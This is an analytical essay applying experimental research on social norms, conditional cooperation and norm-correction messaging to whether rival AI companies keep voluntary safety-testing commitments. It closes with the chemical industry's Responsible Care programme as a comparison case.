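None of these race models contains Bicchieri's norm term. They explain how a rival's conduct changes what a lab loses by restraint or what its restraint achieves, but they cannot show whether a lab would keep a promise against its own interests because others think it should. Han and colleagues' model comes closest, with a punishment that falls only on those who promised. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about society's losses.

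Part of the pressure to hurry would remain even if labs trusted each other completely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into discounting, shared hazard and a contest. Discounting makes a lab hurry even without rivals, because it prefers profits now to profits later. Shared hazard leads a lab to take too much risk when others would bear most of the harm from a disaster. The contest is the wish to be ahead of someone else, and confidence that rivals will hold back affects this incentive most directly. The paper also reports a result by Bueno de Mesquita and others that splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources from safety towards speed.

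Nobody has measured the effective hazard, the quantity that matters most in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Labs that disagree about how dangerous their AI models are will also disagree about the effective hazard, and a lab that thinks it is low may race even against a rival it trusts. To that rival, racing would look like bad faith. Better evidence about the AI models might settle the disagreement, but better evidence about the rival's conduct would not.

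*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) casts some doubt on how closely people follow these calculations. Participants made safe or unsafe choices in a simplified race. Raising the maximum risk from 0.6 to 0.9 did not significantly change how often they chose the unsafe option, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In analyses that were not preregistered, unsafe choices depended on a participant's position in the race and on what had happened earlier, including the rival's moves. If lab leaders behave similarly, a company that has fallen behind may take risks that its own estimate of the danger does not justify.

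## Laboratory experiments on which expectation people follow

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, tested the two kinds of expectation against each other in the dictator game. In this game, one participant, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. The researchers pushed dictators' expectations towards either selfishness or fairness. Sometimes the two kinds of expectation conflicted, so a dictator might expect other dictators to keep the money but believe those dictators thought people should share it.

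When the two expectations conflicted, Bicchieri and Xiao found that dictators followed what they expected others to do, and their beliefs about what others approved of had no significant effect. This fits the empirical half of Bicchieri's definition of a social norm better than the normative half, which implies that dictators should also have shared less when they believed that nobody demanded it. The dictators behaved more like followers of a descriptive norm.

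Approval could still have influenced dictators indirectly. Someone who hears that others approve of sharing may conclude that those people also share, and then share for that reason. The analysis in *Do the Right Thing* controls for what dictators expected others to do, so its estimate of approval's effect would exclude this influence.

### What people infer from deeds and from approval

Bicchieri, Dimant and Sonderegger (2019), in *It's Not A Lie If You Believe It*, tested how much people infer from approval. They described to 300 online participants an earlier experiment in which people could lie for money. Of those told that most people in it had not lied, 77 percent concluded that most also disapproved of lying. Of those told that most people had disapproved of lying, only 48 percent concluded that most had been honest. Participants were therefore more willing to infer approval of honesty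 from honest conduct than to infer honest conduct from approval.

Other people's approval has more influence on people who don't know how others behave. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, used a task in which a participant moves a circle across a screen to a finishing line, past a red traffic light. She starts with a dollar and loses five cents every second. The researchers tell her that the rule is to wait for green, which takes 12 seconds. Nobody punishes her for jumping the light, and her choice affects no one else. The researchers asked one group what they would do if various shares of other people disapproved of jumping the light, and another group what they would do if various shares waited.

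| What participants learned about others | Share who would wait if 0–20% of others did this | Share who would wait if 81–100% of others did this |
|---|---|---|
| Others disapprove of jumping the light | 35% | 56% |
| Others wait for green | 29% | 56% |

When considered separately, the two expectations had effects of similar size. Public disapproval might therefore influence a lab whose leaders know little about their rivals' testing, but lose much of its influence once the leaders have good evidence that the rivals have stopped testing.

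### Paying for accurate beliefs

These experiments depend on knowing what participants believe, but people may answer carelessly or say what makes them look good. Experimenters therefore pay for accurate answers. This is simple for empirical expectations, because the researcher knows how earlier participants behaved. Gächter and colleagues asked 95 people who had never done the traffic-light task to guess how many others had waited. The median guess was 60 percent, and the true figure was 58 percent among participants who had first answered questions about what waiting would cost them.

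The payment for correctly guessing what others will give has to be small. Someone who has given generously to a common fund loses money if the others give nothing. If a correct guess paid well, she could insure herself against that loss by guessing that they will give nothing, even if she expects them to be generous.

Normative expectations are harder to check, because no record shows whether an act is right, but researchers can check beliefs about what other people consider right. They ask each participant how appropriate *most people* would find an act, and pay for answers that match the other participants' answers. Of the 99 people whom Gächter and colleagues asked, nearly 80 percent thought most people would find waiting at the light very appropriate, and 90 percent thought most would find jumping it at least somewhat inappropriate. However, participants can earn the money by choosing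 the most obvious answer, whether or not anyone would enforce the norm it describes.

Researchers also need to know whether a person would act differently if her expectations changed. The strategy method tests this by asking participants in advance what they would do in every possible situation. One answer may then count for real money, so they have a reason to answer honestly.

### Why cooperation decays among willing people

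Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used the strategy method with 44 students in Zurich. Four players each received 20 tokens, which they could keep or contribute to a common project. If gᵢ is the contribution of player i, that player earns

πᵢ = 20 − gᵢ + 0.4(g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄).

A player who contributes a token gets 0.4 back and so loses 0.6, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. If all four players contribute all 20 of their tokens, each earns 32, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything earns 44.

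Each student stated how much she would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. Contributing a token also costs a student the same amount and benefits the group equally, whatever the others contribute. A lab might copy a rival because restraint has become a greater sacrifice or less useful, but neither reason applies in this experiment.

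Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when others did. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, found similar proportions among 140 students:

| Type of player | Fischbacher and colleagues | Fischbacher and Gächter |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes more when others do | 50% | 55% |
| Never contributes | 30% | 23% |
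| Contributes more up to a point, then less | 14% | 12% |
| Other patterns | 7% | 10% |

Most conditional cooperators contribute slightly less than the others do. Of the 22 in the first experiment, only four matched the others exactly. Only 12 percent of these students' answers were above what the others had contributed.

Fischbacher and Gächter also had participants play ten rounds in groups that changed every round, and paid them for accurately predicting what the others would contribute. Both contributions and predictions fell in all six sessions. Participants revised their predictions gradually, with each new prediction lying between the previous one and what the others had just contributed.

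To see how this produces decay, suppose that four players each contribute 80 percent of what they expect from the others, and that each begins by expecting 10 tokens.

1. In the first round, everyone contributes 8.
2. Each player expected 10 and saw 8, so she lowers her expectation halfway, to 9.
3. In the second round, everyone contributes 80 percent of 9, which is 7.2.
4. Expectations fall to 8.1 and contributions to about 6.5.

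By the tenth round, everyone contributes 3.1 tokens. In general, if players contribute a fraction a of what they expect and move their expectations a fraction λ of the way towards what they see, the expectation b changes according to

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ[1 − λ(1 − a)].

Here a is 0.8 and λ is 0.5, so expectations shrink by 10 percent per round. They stay constant only if a is 1, meaning players match each other exactly. Nobody in the example is a free rider or becomes less willing to cooperate. Fischbacher and Gächter likewise conclude that cooperation would decline even without free riders. In their simulations, beliefs fell because contributions fell, and did not start the decline.

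One free rider can also drive down contributions among people who match perfectly. Suppose three players contribute exactly what they expect from the others and the fourth contributes nothing. Each of the three then sees the others contribute, on average, two-thirds of what she expected. If she moves her expectation halfway toward that average after each round, her contribution falls from 10 tokens in the first round to 1.9 in the tenth.

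The threshold models described earlier treat compliance as all or nothing, but labs can reduce their testing by degrees. A lab that believes its rivals test for six weeks might test for five and consider this roughly the industry standard. If its rivals reason the same way, testing can shrink a great deal without any company deciding to abandon it.

Players learning that free riding pays does not fully explain the decay in cooperation. Fischbacher and Gächter point to a 1988 experiment by James Andreoni in which cooperation recovered after a restart. In their own game, players could respond to a free rider only by contributing less, which hurt everyone. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players punish one another directly. Players punished free riders heavily even though this cost them money and brought them no material benefit, and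 they punished more severely the further someone fell below the group's standard.

### Seeing others break a rule

People in a public goods game might contribute less simply because they dislike earning less than a free rider. Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022), in *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*, removed this motive by ensuring that no participant's choice affected another participant or another participant's charity. Each of 842 students at the University of Pennsylvania chose a charity. In every round, the student and the charity each started with 100 units, worth ten dollars, and the student could give to the charity, take from it or leave both amounts unchanged.

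Separate surveys confirmed that people considered taking from the charity the least appropriate choice. Even so, between 42 and 45 percent of students took money in the first round, which everyone played alone. For the next 19 rounds the researchers placed the students in groups of two or four, under one of three conditions:

| What students could see | Average change in the charity's balance from the first round |
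|---|---|
| Nothing about the others | −4.9 units |
| What the others in the group gave or took | −21.9 units |
| The same, and whether each of the others had correctly answered a question about baseball | −7.5 units |

The change in the first condition was not statistically significant. In the second, students gave about 0.24 units less for every unit that others took on average, but they did not give more when others gave. Bicchieri and colleagues suggest that people interpret the evidence in their own favour, because they gain by copying someone who takes and lose by copying someone who gives.

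The baseball question made students respond to good examples too. In that condition, they gave 0.20 units more for every unit others gave and 0.12 less for every unit others took. The proposed explanation is that a trivial similarity made students feel they belonged to the same group. The evidence for this is incomplete because the experiment had no condition that randomly assigned "correct" and "incorrect" labels, which would have ruled out an effect of the extra information itself. But donations did fall most in groups split evenly between right and wrong answers.

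Gächter and colleagues found the same imbalance when more than 7,000 participants repeated the traffic-light task while watching up to six others. Of those who watched nobody, 77 percent waited. Seeing others wait made no significant difference. When one person in a group of two or more jumped the light, compliance fell by about eight percentage points. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with a similar incentive to break the rule, in which violations also triggered further violations.

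Seeing violations can also change normative expectations. In an additional experiment with 490 people, Gächter and colleagues found that after watching others jump the light, participants considered jumping it less inappropriate, but considered waiting just as appropriate as before. Bicchieri and colleagues found evidence of a similar change in the charity game. A lab's broken promise could therefore weaken both expectations among its rivals, even if everyone who wanted labs to be careful still does.

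### Believing what is convenient

Participants in those experiments saw what others did. Lab leaders often have to guess, and they may prefer a guess that excuses what they already want to do. In their main experiment, Bicchieri, Dimant and Sonderegger asked online participants to roll an electronic die and report the result. Reporting a five paid 25 cents, and any other number paid nothing. The researchers said they could not trace the rolls. If everyone were honest, about 17 percent would report a five.

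Before rolling a die, participants could earn another 25 cents by correctly answering a question about an earlier study. Some had to say whether most people in that study had lied, and others whether most had thought lying acceptable. Some participants knew before answering that they would roll the die themselves, while the rest found out only afterward.

| Question about the earlier study | When participants learned they would roll | Answered that most lied, or that most approved | Reported a five |
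|---|---|---|---|
| Did most people lie? | After answering | 38.1% | 21.4% |
| Did most people lie? | Before answering | 62.7% | 40.5% |
| Did most people approve of lying? | After answering | 34.9% | 38.0% |
| Did most people approve of lying? | Before answering | 39.4% | 40.2% |

Most people in the earlier study had been honest, and 83 percent had disapproved of lying. Participants who knew they would soon have a chance to lie were much more likely to say, wrongly, that most people had lied. Their beliefs about approval hardly changed. Bicchieri and colleagues argue that participants had no need to distort those beliefs, because thinking that others disapproved of lying did not stop them from lying. The published version, *It's not a lie if you believe the norm does not apply* (Bicchieri, Dimant and Sonderegger, 2023), also concludes that conditional norm followers distort their beliefs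 to justify behavior that benefits them.

Some participants may only have been preparing an excuse they did not believe. But the lowest rate of suspicious reports, 21.4 percent, came from people who had considered how others behaved before they had any reason to think badly of them. They apparently found it hard to abandon an honest opinion once they had formed it. A lab's leaders might similarly judge their rivals more fairly if they formed their opinion long before they had a launch date to defend.

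Changing people's beliefs about others may not change their own conduct. An experiment by Johannes Abeler and others (2018), discussed by Bicchieri and colleagues, changed what people believed about how common lying was but had no effect on how much they lied. One explanation Bicchieri and colleagues give is that opposing motives, such as following the norm and wanting to appear honest, cancelled each other out.

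### People who obey anyway

The traffic-light experiments are also the best evidence here that many people follow rules regardless of what others do. Gächter and colleagues ran them with 14,034 participants in all. In the basic version, where people acted alone and anonymously, 70 percent waited for green. Among those who first had to answer questions about the cost of waiting, 58 percent waited. In a version with no traffic light, where the rule was to wait until a cross disappeared, 60 percent followed the rule. On average, participants gave up nearly half of what they could have earned.

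When the researchers asked participants what they would do at each level of compliance by others, 20 percent said they would always wait and 34 percent said they never would. Only 31 percent were conditional followers, the group on which Bicchieri's theory concentrates, who would wait only if enough others did. The rest showed no consistent pattern. The proportions were similar when the question was about others' disapproval.

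Because so many people are at the extremes, violations need not spread until nobody complies. Suppose people first expect almost everyone to wait, then repeatedly correct their expectations to match what they see. A straight line through the answers at the lowest and highest levels of compliance implies that waiting would settle at about 38 percent. People's behavior while watching others implies a much higher figure, about 75 percent, because 55 percent waited even after seeing six people jump the light. These are rough calculations from single decisions, and Gächter and colleagues warn that people who observe violations repeatedly might comply less. Both figures are far from the near-total collapse that can occur in public goods games.

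A small industry has less of this protection. If each of five labs had a 20 percent chance of being an unconditional follower, there would be a 33 percent chance that none of them was. Competition could make this worse if labs that always test lose customers to those that do not.

Gächter and colleagues also gave people stronger reasons to comply. In one version, jumping the light cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, which raised compliance from 55 to 61 percent. The share who would wait whatever others did or thought rose from about 27 to 39 percent. A safety rule that protects people from serious harm may therefore win more unconditional support than an arbitrary traffic-light rule. Adding a 10 percent chance of losing all earnings for jumping the light made almost no difference, but a 90 percent chance raised compliance to 78 percent.

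### From students to AI companies

Nearly all these participants were students or online workers who decided alone, and waiting for the green light cost them 60 cents. An AI company may have billions of dollars at stake. Just asking people to work out what waiting would cost reduced compliance from 70 to 58 percent, and companies have departments that do this. The higher stakes therefore probably make labs less likely to comply than the participants were. But an untested model could do far more harm than the loss of a one-dollar donation, which should matter to leaders who believe the danger is real.

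Gächter and colleagues found that people responded to the share of others who broke the rule, not the number. Because there are few AI labs, each lab that breaks a commitment is a larger share of the group, which probably makes each violation more damaging.

Repeated contact could help sustain labs' commitments. Fischbacher and Gächter changed the groups every round to limit strategic behaviour, whereas labs face the same rivals for years and can respond to what they do. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model restrain themselves more easily when they can see one another, but in the charity game students who could see one another behaved worse, probably because they could not punish someone who took money or reward someone who gave. Publicising a lab's broken promise might therefore encourage imitation unless the lab is also penalised for breaking it.

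The charity game also suggests that labs would respond better to good examples if their leaders saw themselves as members of one profession. Researchers at competing companies who have studied or worked together may well feel this way, but the executives who compete for customers may not, and they might see a foreign rival as even more of an outsider.

The race experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is closer to the situation of labs, and participants' unsafe choices depended partly on their rival's earlier moves. But taking risks may also make a rival more likely to win, so participants could have been responding to the competition rather than to a broken norm. A researcher could separate the two by telling participants how people behaved in other races, since those people cannot beat them to the prize.

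Companies also make their promises in public, while most of these experiments guaranteed anonymity. A lab that breaks a promise has to explain itself to journalists, employees and possibly a court, which should make it more cautious than an anonymous participant. Its lawyers and communications staff can also search for evidence that rivals have done worse. A participant who lies about a die roll has to convince only herself that everyone does it, whereas a lab's leaders may have to convince a safety team that knows how rivals test. The team would limit convenient beliefs about rivals if it could speak freely and had some say over the launch.

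## Attempts to change behaviour by correcting beliefs about others

Participants in the charity and traffic-light experiments learned about strangers they would never meet. Outside the laboratory, people have beliefs about what their neighbours and colleagues do and approve of, and some of these beliefs are badly wrong. If a false belief keeps people from doing something they would otherwise do, correcting it should change their behaviour without a new law or payment. Researchers have tried this many times. Some attempts produced large improvements, others had no effect, and some people behaved worse afterwards.

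### Husbands who misjudged their neighbours

In Saudi Arabia, husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives take a job. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports an experiment with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men attended in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city, and the average man knew 15 of the others in the room. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then offered a prize for the best guess of how many others in the room had agreed. The average guess was 63 percent, and 72 percent of the men guessed too low, a clear case of pluralistic ignorance.

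Next, the researchers showed a random half of the men the true figure for their own group. Every man then chose between a five-dollar gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask what had happened since.

| Outcome | Men who did not see the true figure | Men who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
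| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Average guess of support among neighbours | 43.9% | 56.6% |

The difference in employment was not statistically significant. The later figures also rely on what husbands reported, and some wives may have applied for jobs simply because they had joined the service. Still, the pattern of sign-ups suggests that the information worked by correcting beliefs. Sign-ups rose from 21 to 34 percent among men who had not overestimated support, and fell slightly, from 31 to 28 percent, among those who had. (The gap between these two responses could be due to chance.)

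Bursztyn and colleagues changed only a normative expectation. They did not tell the men how many wives worked outside the home. The share was about 8 percent in this sample, and learning that might well have discouraged them. Approval therefore affected conduct even though few people were acting on it, whereas the dictators in Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment followed what others did and ignored what others approved of. One possible reason is that neighbours can see whether a man's wife goes out to work, while nobody could identify a selfish dictator. Labs resemble the husbands in this respect, because outsiders can see what they release.

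Bursztyn and colleagues also worked with a survey company that was hiring about 300 women, who could make calls from home or earn 20 percent more by interviewing people in shopping malls. Among those told nothing about men's opinions, 18 percent chose the malls. The share was 15 percentage points higher among women who were told that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

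The error seems to persist because people don't discuss the subject. In another national survey, men who rarely discussed it with friends and relatives misjudged opinion far more than men who often did. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely confirms the underestimate among students at King Saud University, but reports a very different pattern for questions about how women's work affects the family. People may therefore misjudge others' support for a principle without making the same mistake about others' views of its consequences. A survey of lab leaders could likewise give different results for "companies should test their models" and "companies should accept a six-week delay".

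### Doctors who prescribed more than their peers

Medical prescribing is closer to the labs' situation, since professionals make the decisions inside organisations and the public bears much of the harm when they are careless. Unnecessary antibiotics help bacteria become resistant to treatment. Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues (2016), in *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics*, identified 1,581 general practices in England whose antibiotic prescribing was in the top fifth for their area. England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to every doctor in half of these practices, telling them that their practice prescribed more antibiotics than 80 percent of others nearby.

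Over the next six months, the practices that received the letter prescribed 3.3 percent fewer antibiotics than the rest, or an estimated 73,406 fewer items, at a cost of about six pence per item avoided. The difference disappeared once the other practices received the letter too. Posters and leaflets aimed at patients had no significant effect.

But the trial cannot show that doctors changed because they had been wrong about their peers, since nobody asked them what they had believed. The letter combined the comparison with a prestigious sender and three suggestions for prescribing less, and Hallsworth and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of these elements. Some doctors may already have known that they prescribed a lot, and reacted to learning that the Chief Medical Officer knew it too.

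The letter also had less effect in larger practices. The average reduction was 4.27 items per 1,000 people, and the reduction was 0.47 items smaller for each additional 1,000 patients in a practice. If that trend continued in a straight line, the effect would reach zero at roughly 16,000 patients, compared with about 6,600 in a typical practice. The trial does not show why size mattered, but the pattern is a reason to doubt that a letter would have much effect on a company with thousands of employees.

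### Why good performers slip back

Hallsworth and colleagues wrote only to practices that were doing badly, whereas Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, gave comparisons to everyone. They read the electricity meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, and left notes on the doors stating how much the household and the average neighbour had used. On half the notes, they also drew a happy face for households below the average or a sad face for those above it.

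| Earlier electricity use | Change after a note with figures only (kWh per day) | Change after a note with figures and a face (kWh per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | −1.22 | −1.72 |
| Below average | +0.89 | +0.24 (not significant) |
| All households, weighted by number | −0.05 | −0.62 |

Frugal households whose notes had no happy face used more after learning that they were frugal. This boomerang effect cancelled nearly all the savings. Three weeks after the second note, these households were still using 0.98 units more than at first, while the heavy users' savings were no longer statistically significant. Every group in the experiment received a note, and households that happen to have a low reading tend to use more later anyway. However, the same drift should have appeared among the frugal households that received a happy face, and their use hardly rose.

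Suppose an industry body announces that labs test their models for six weeks on average. A lab that tests for two weeks may feel pressure to do more, but a lab that tests for ten learns that it could test for a month less and still look normal. The happy face result suggests that the body could counter this by publishing approval with the figures, for instance by praising the longest tests as the standard to meet. In Bicchieri's terms, the face adds a normative expectation to an empirical one. It was enough to preserve a saving of about one unit of electricity a day, but that is a very small sacrifice compared with giving up a month's sales.

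Another remedy is to choose a comparison in which the recipient does badly. *Provision of social norms feedback to general practices* describes a later English trial with practices whose prescribing had been rising by more than 4 percent a year. Many were not among the heaviest prescribers, so they received a letter that compared trends instead, stating that 80 percent of practices had reduced or stabilised their prescribing. Health officials can send different letters to thousands of practices, but the handful of AI labs follow all the news about one another, so a message meant for the labs doing worst would soon reach those doing best.

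### What is left after correcting for publication bias

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) combined 89 randomised trials of messages about health behaviour, with 85,759 participants. The average effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and it disappeared after correction for publication bias. This bias arises because researchers and journals are more likely to publish successful interventions than failed ones, and it can make a useless method look effective. No type of norm message did significantly better than the others.

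Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, obtained a similar result from 144 estimates in 91 field studies. After correction, they estimated a 98.4 percent probability that the average effect was zero. For the 32 estimates of social comparisons like the one in San Marcos, the average effect fell from 0.077 standard deviations to 0.008. Without the adjustment for small studies reporting larger effects, the full data set no longer favoured either an effect or no effect, although the social comparison estimates still moderately favoured no effect.

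Messages about a growing trend have not done much better. *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, from the newsletter Regression to the Meat, reviews attempts to reduce meat eating by telling people that a growing number of others are cutting down, and describes the effects as small and mostly null. An announcement that a growing number of labs are publishing safety frameworks would be the same kind of message.

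These reviews make it unwise to expect much from a general campaign. But as Papakonstantinou and colleagues note, few of the health trials checked whether the message had changed what people believed. A trial could therefore fail because people already knew the truth, did not believe the message, or believed it and did not care. In the Saudi experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues measured the error first, found that it was large, and later confirmed that the correction had lasted. Publication bias favours single striking successes like this one, though the second experiment with job-seeking women makes luck a less plausible explanation.

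### Groups that stay with a rule most would gladly leave

Correct beliefs about what others want may not be enough to change behaviour. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied 1,020 students in 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each round, the students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue, so blue became the norm. Then one student after another began to earn more from green, until all of them did. The students knew this would happen, which ruled out pluralistic ignorance. But partners who chose different colours paid a penalty. A student's penalty was larger when fewer people in the group had chosen her colour, so whoever switched first lost the most.

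Let b be the benefit of choosing the colour one now prefers, and p the maximum penalty. A student who expects to speed up the group's change by γ rounds will switch when the share of others who have switched reaches

f = ½ − ½(1 + γ)b/p.

The group's tipping threshold is the value of f when γ = 0, because beyond that point even people who think they have no influence will switch. If b/p is 0.14, the threshold is 43 percent, and a student would go first only if she believed that doing so would bring the change forward by about six rounds. If b/p is 0.4, one and a half rounds are enough.

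| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Students choose the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Baseline with an opinion poll | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Baseline with information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Baseline with smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
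| Baseline with a reward for those who switch first | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Baseline with faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The baseline groups stayed with blue although every member would have gained from switching together. Students could have worked out most of what the poll showed about one another's preferences, but the poll gave everyone the same evidence at the same time, so each student could expect the others to act on it. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that interventions should coordinate expectations as well as change costs and benefits. For labs, this suggests that a joint announcement could achieve more than telling each chief executive the same facts privately.

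Faster news did not help, and in most groups it reduced the number of attempts to start a change, apparently because students quickly saw that most others were still choosing blue. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms find it easier to keep pacing when they can see one another. Both results can hold if visibility helps preserve whatever pattern already exists. Close observation of rivals would then reassure labs that were already restraining themselves, but would keep showing racing labs that nobody had stopped.

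Students who could set the penalty themselves raised it over time, especially after losing money to a partner who had chosen the other colour, and so discouraged the change that would have benefited them. Investors who want a safer industry could make the same mistake by withdrawing money from the first company to slow down.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a determined minority can overturn a convention. The researchers recruited 194 people into ten online groups and paid them to agree with a random partner on a name for a face. Once a group had settled on a name, they added confederates who always used a different one. Minorities below 25 percent failed, and on average only 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. Where the minority was 25 to 31 percent of the group, at least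 72 percent of people adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, the successful minority had only one more confederate than the unsuccessful one.

In an industry of six labs, two would exceed the 25 percent threshold. But Centola and colleagues warn that this figure is not universal, and their participants' only reason to resist was the penalty for failing to match. Using a new name costs nothing once others use it, whereas testing a model remains expensive even if every rival does it. The result therefore applies much better to choosing which tests to run than to deciding whether to test. Even then, Baronchelli, who worked on the naming experiment, cautions that a spontaneous consensus may not be the best option, so two influential labs could draw the others towards a poor set of tests.

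### When a correction can work

The successes and failures follow a pattern that a simple threshold model makes precise. Suppose a lab has five rivals and will test its models fully only if it believes that at least T of them do so. It believes that B of them do, and the true number is N. A published report moves its belief a fraction w of the way from B to N, where w is its trust in the source. The report will persuade a lab that is not testing to start only if

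B < T ≤ B + w(N − B).

Correcting a lab's belief about its rivals can lead it to test only if the lab underestimates how many of them test, trusts the source, and would test if it believed enough of them did. Suppose a lab believes that two rivals test, would test if it believed three did, and is told that four do. It must trust the report enough to move its estimate at least halfway to four. The report changes nothing if the lab's belief is already correct, and it moves the lab further from testing if fewer rivals test than the lab believed. It also has no effect on a lab that ignores the source or would make the same choice whatever it believed about its rivals.

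An accurate report of how many labs run safety tests can lead one lab to start testing and another to stop. Suppose three rivals test. A lab that expected two, and tests only if at least three others do, will start if it fully trusts the report. A lab that expected five, and tests only if at least four others do, will stop if it revises its estimate more than halfway toward three. Publishing the true number helps on balance only if, among labs near their thresholds, more underestimate the number than overestimate it, and if the conduct of those that underestimate it matters as much.

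### The conditions in the AI industry

Nobody has published a measurement of what lab leaders believe about their rivals' testing or their rivals' private views of it, so it is unknown whether those beliefs are wrong. Staff who move between companies should keep them fairly accurate by sharing what they know, but the men in the Riyadh study knew half the people in the room and still misjudged their views. The study's method would suit labs well. An outside body could anonymously ask senior staff at each company what they think companies ought to do and how they expect the others to answer, then publish the difference between the guesses and the actual answers. With so few companies, it would have to combine the answers carefully to keep them anonymous.

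The truth may be better or worse than people believe, depending on which facts are published. If leaders privately favour restraint but few practise it, figures on opinion could encourage them and figures on conduct could discourage them, as with the Saudi husbands. Publicising that rivals comply helps only if they do. A lab that assumed every Seoul signatory had published its promised safety framework would have learned from METR's list that some had not. Bad news may also have more influence than good news, as it did in the traffic-light experiment.

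Publicising widespread violation may spread it, but concealing it destroys the trust that an organisation would need to correct labs' beliefs later. If an organisation published only favourable results to encourage testing, this would work until one hidden violation became known. Labs would then have good reason to discount everything it had reported. It would do better to publish violations together with clear disapproval, since frugal households increased their consumption when they were shown figures without a face signalling approval or disapproval.

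AI labs have less reason to trust information about each other than the participants in the experiments did. The Saudi men saw the answers that people in the same room had just given. The antibiotic figures came from prescriptions that pharmacies had submitted for payment, so doctors could not easily dismiss them as public relations. A lab's account of its own testing has no such backing, and its rivals know that it benefits if they believe it is careful and slow down in response. An outside assessor with access to several labs would be more credible, provided that no lab could control what it published.

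The last condition is the most doubtful. The Saudi husbands gave up only a five-dollar gift card, and the effect on whether their wives actually had jobs was too small to detect. Doctors who prescribe fewer antibiotics do not lose the market to a competitor, as a lab that delays a launch might. If a lab would launch early even when it was sure that all its rivals were testing, correcting its beliefs about them could not restrain it, and it would be useful to know this before spending money on reassurance.

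## How voluntary safety rules among rivals fared in chemicals, nuclear power and genetics

Geneticists, nuclear power plant owners and American chemical companies have all tried to keep voluntary safety rules that they could gain by breaking. The chemical companies competed for customers and the geneticists competed to publish first, while the plant owners hardly competed at all. Their rules fared very differently, and competition explains only part of the difference.

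### Chemical companies that marked their own work

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the members of the industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, ratified Responsible Care, a programme of six codes with more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt it.

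Under the codes, each company set its own targets. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not specify how much. Every year each chief executive signed a self-assessment and sent it to the association, and no outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but ten years later it had not expelled any company.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions reports that US factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Companies that joined started out dirtier than their peers and improved no faster than non-members, and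 in some models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies or facilities, so there is stronger evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members cut theirs faster than before, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. Membership could also have acted as a "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike. However, members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look worse.

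Members put some pressure on one another. The association held thousands of meetings and forums a year, partly so that the leading companies could identify and embarrass the laggards. One board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In Bicchieri's terms, managers had reason to believe that their peers wanted improvement but little reason to fear punishment. Nobody measured those beliefs, so the study cannot show whether laggards ignored the expectation or assumed that other companies were not serious about it either.

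The association later replaced self-assessment with outside audits. It launched mandatory certification in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete it. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, comparing members with non-members before and after the change. They found no discernible effect on emissions, on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either.

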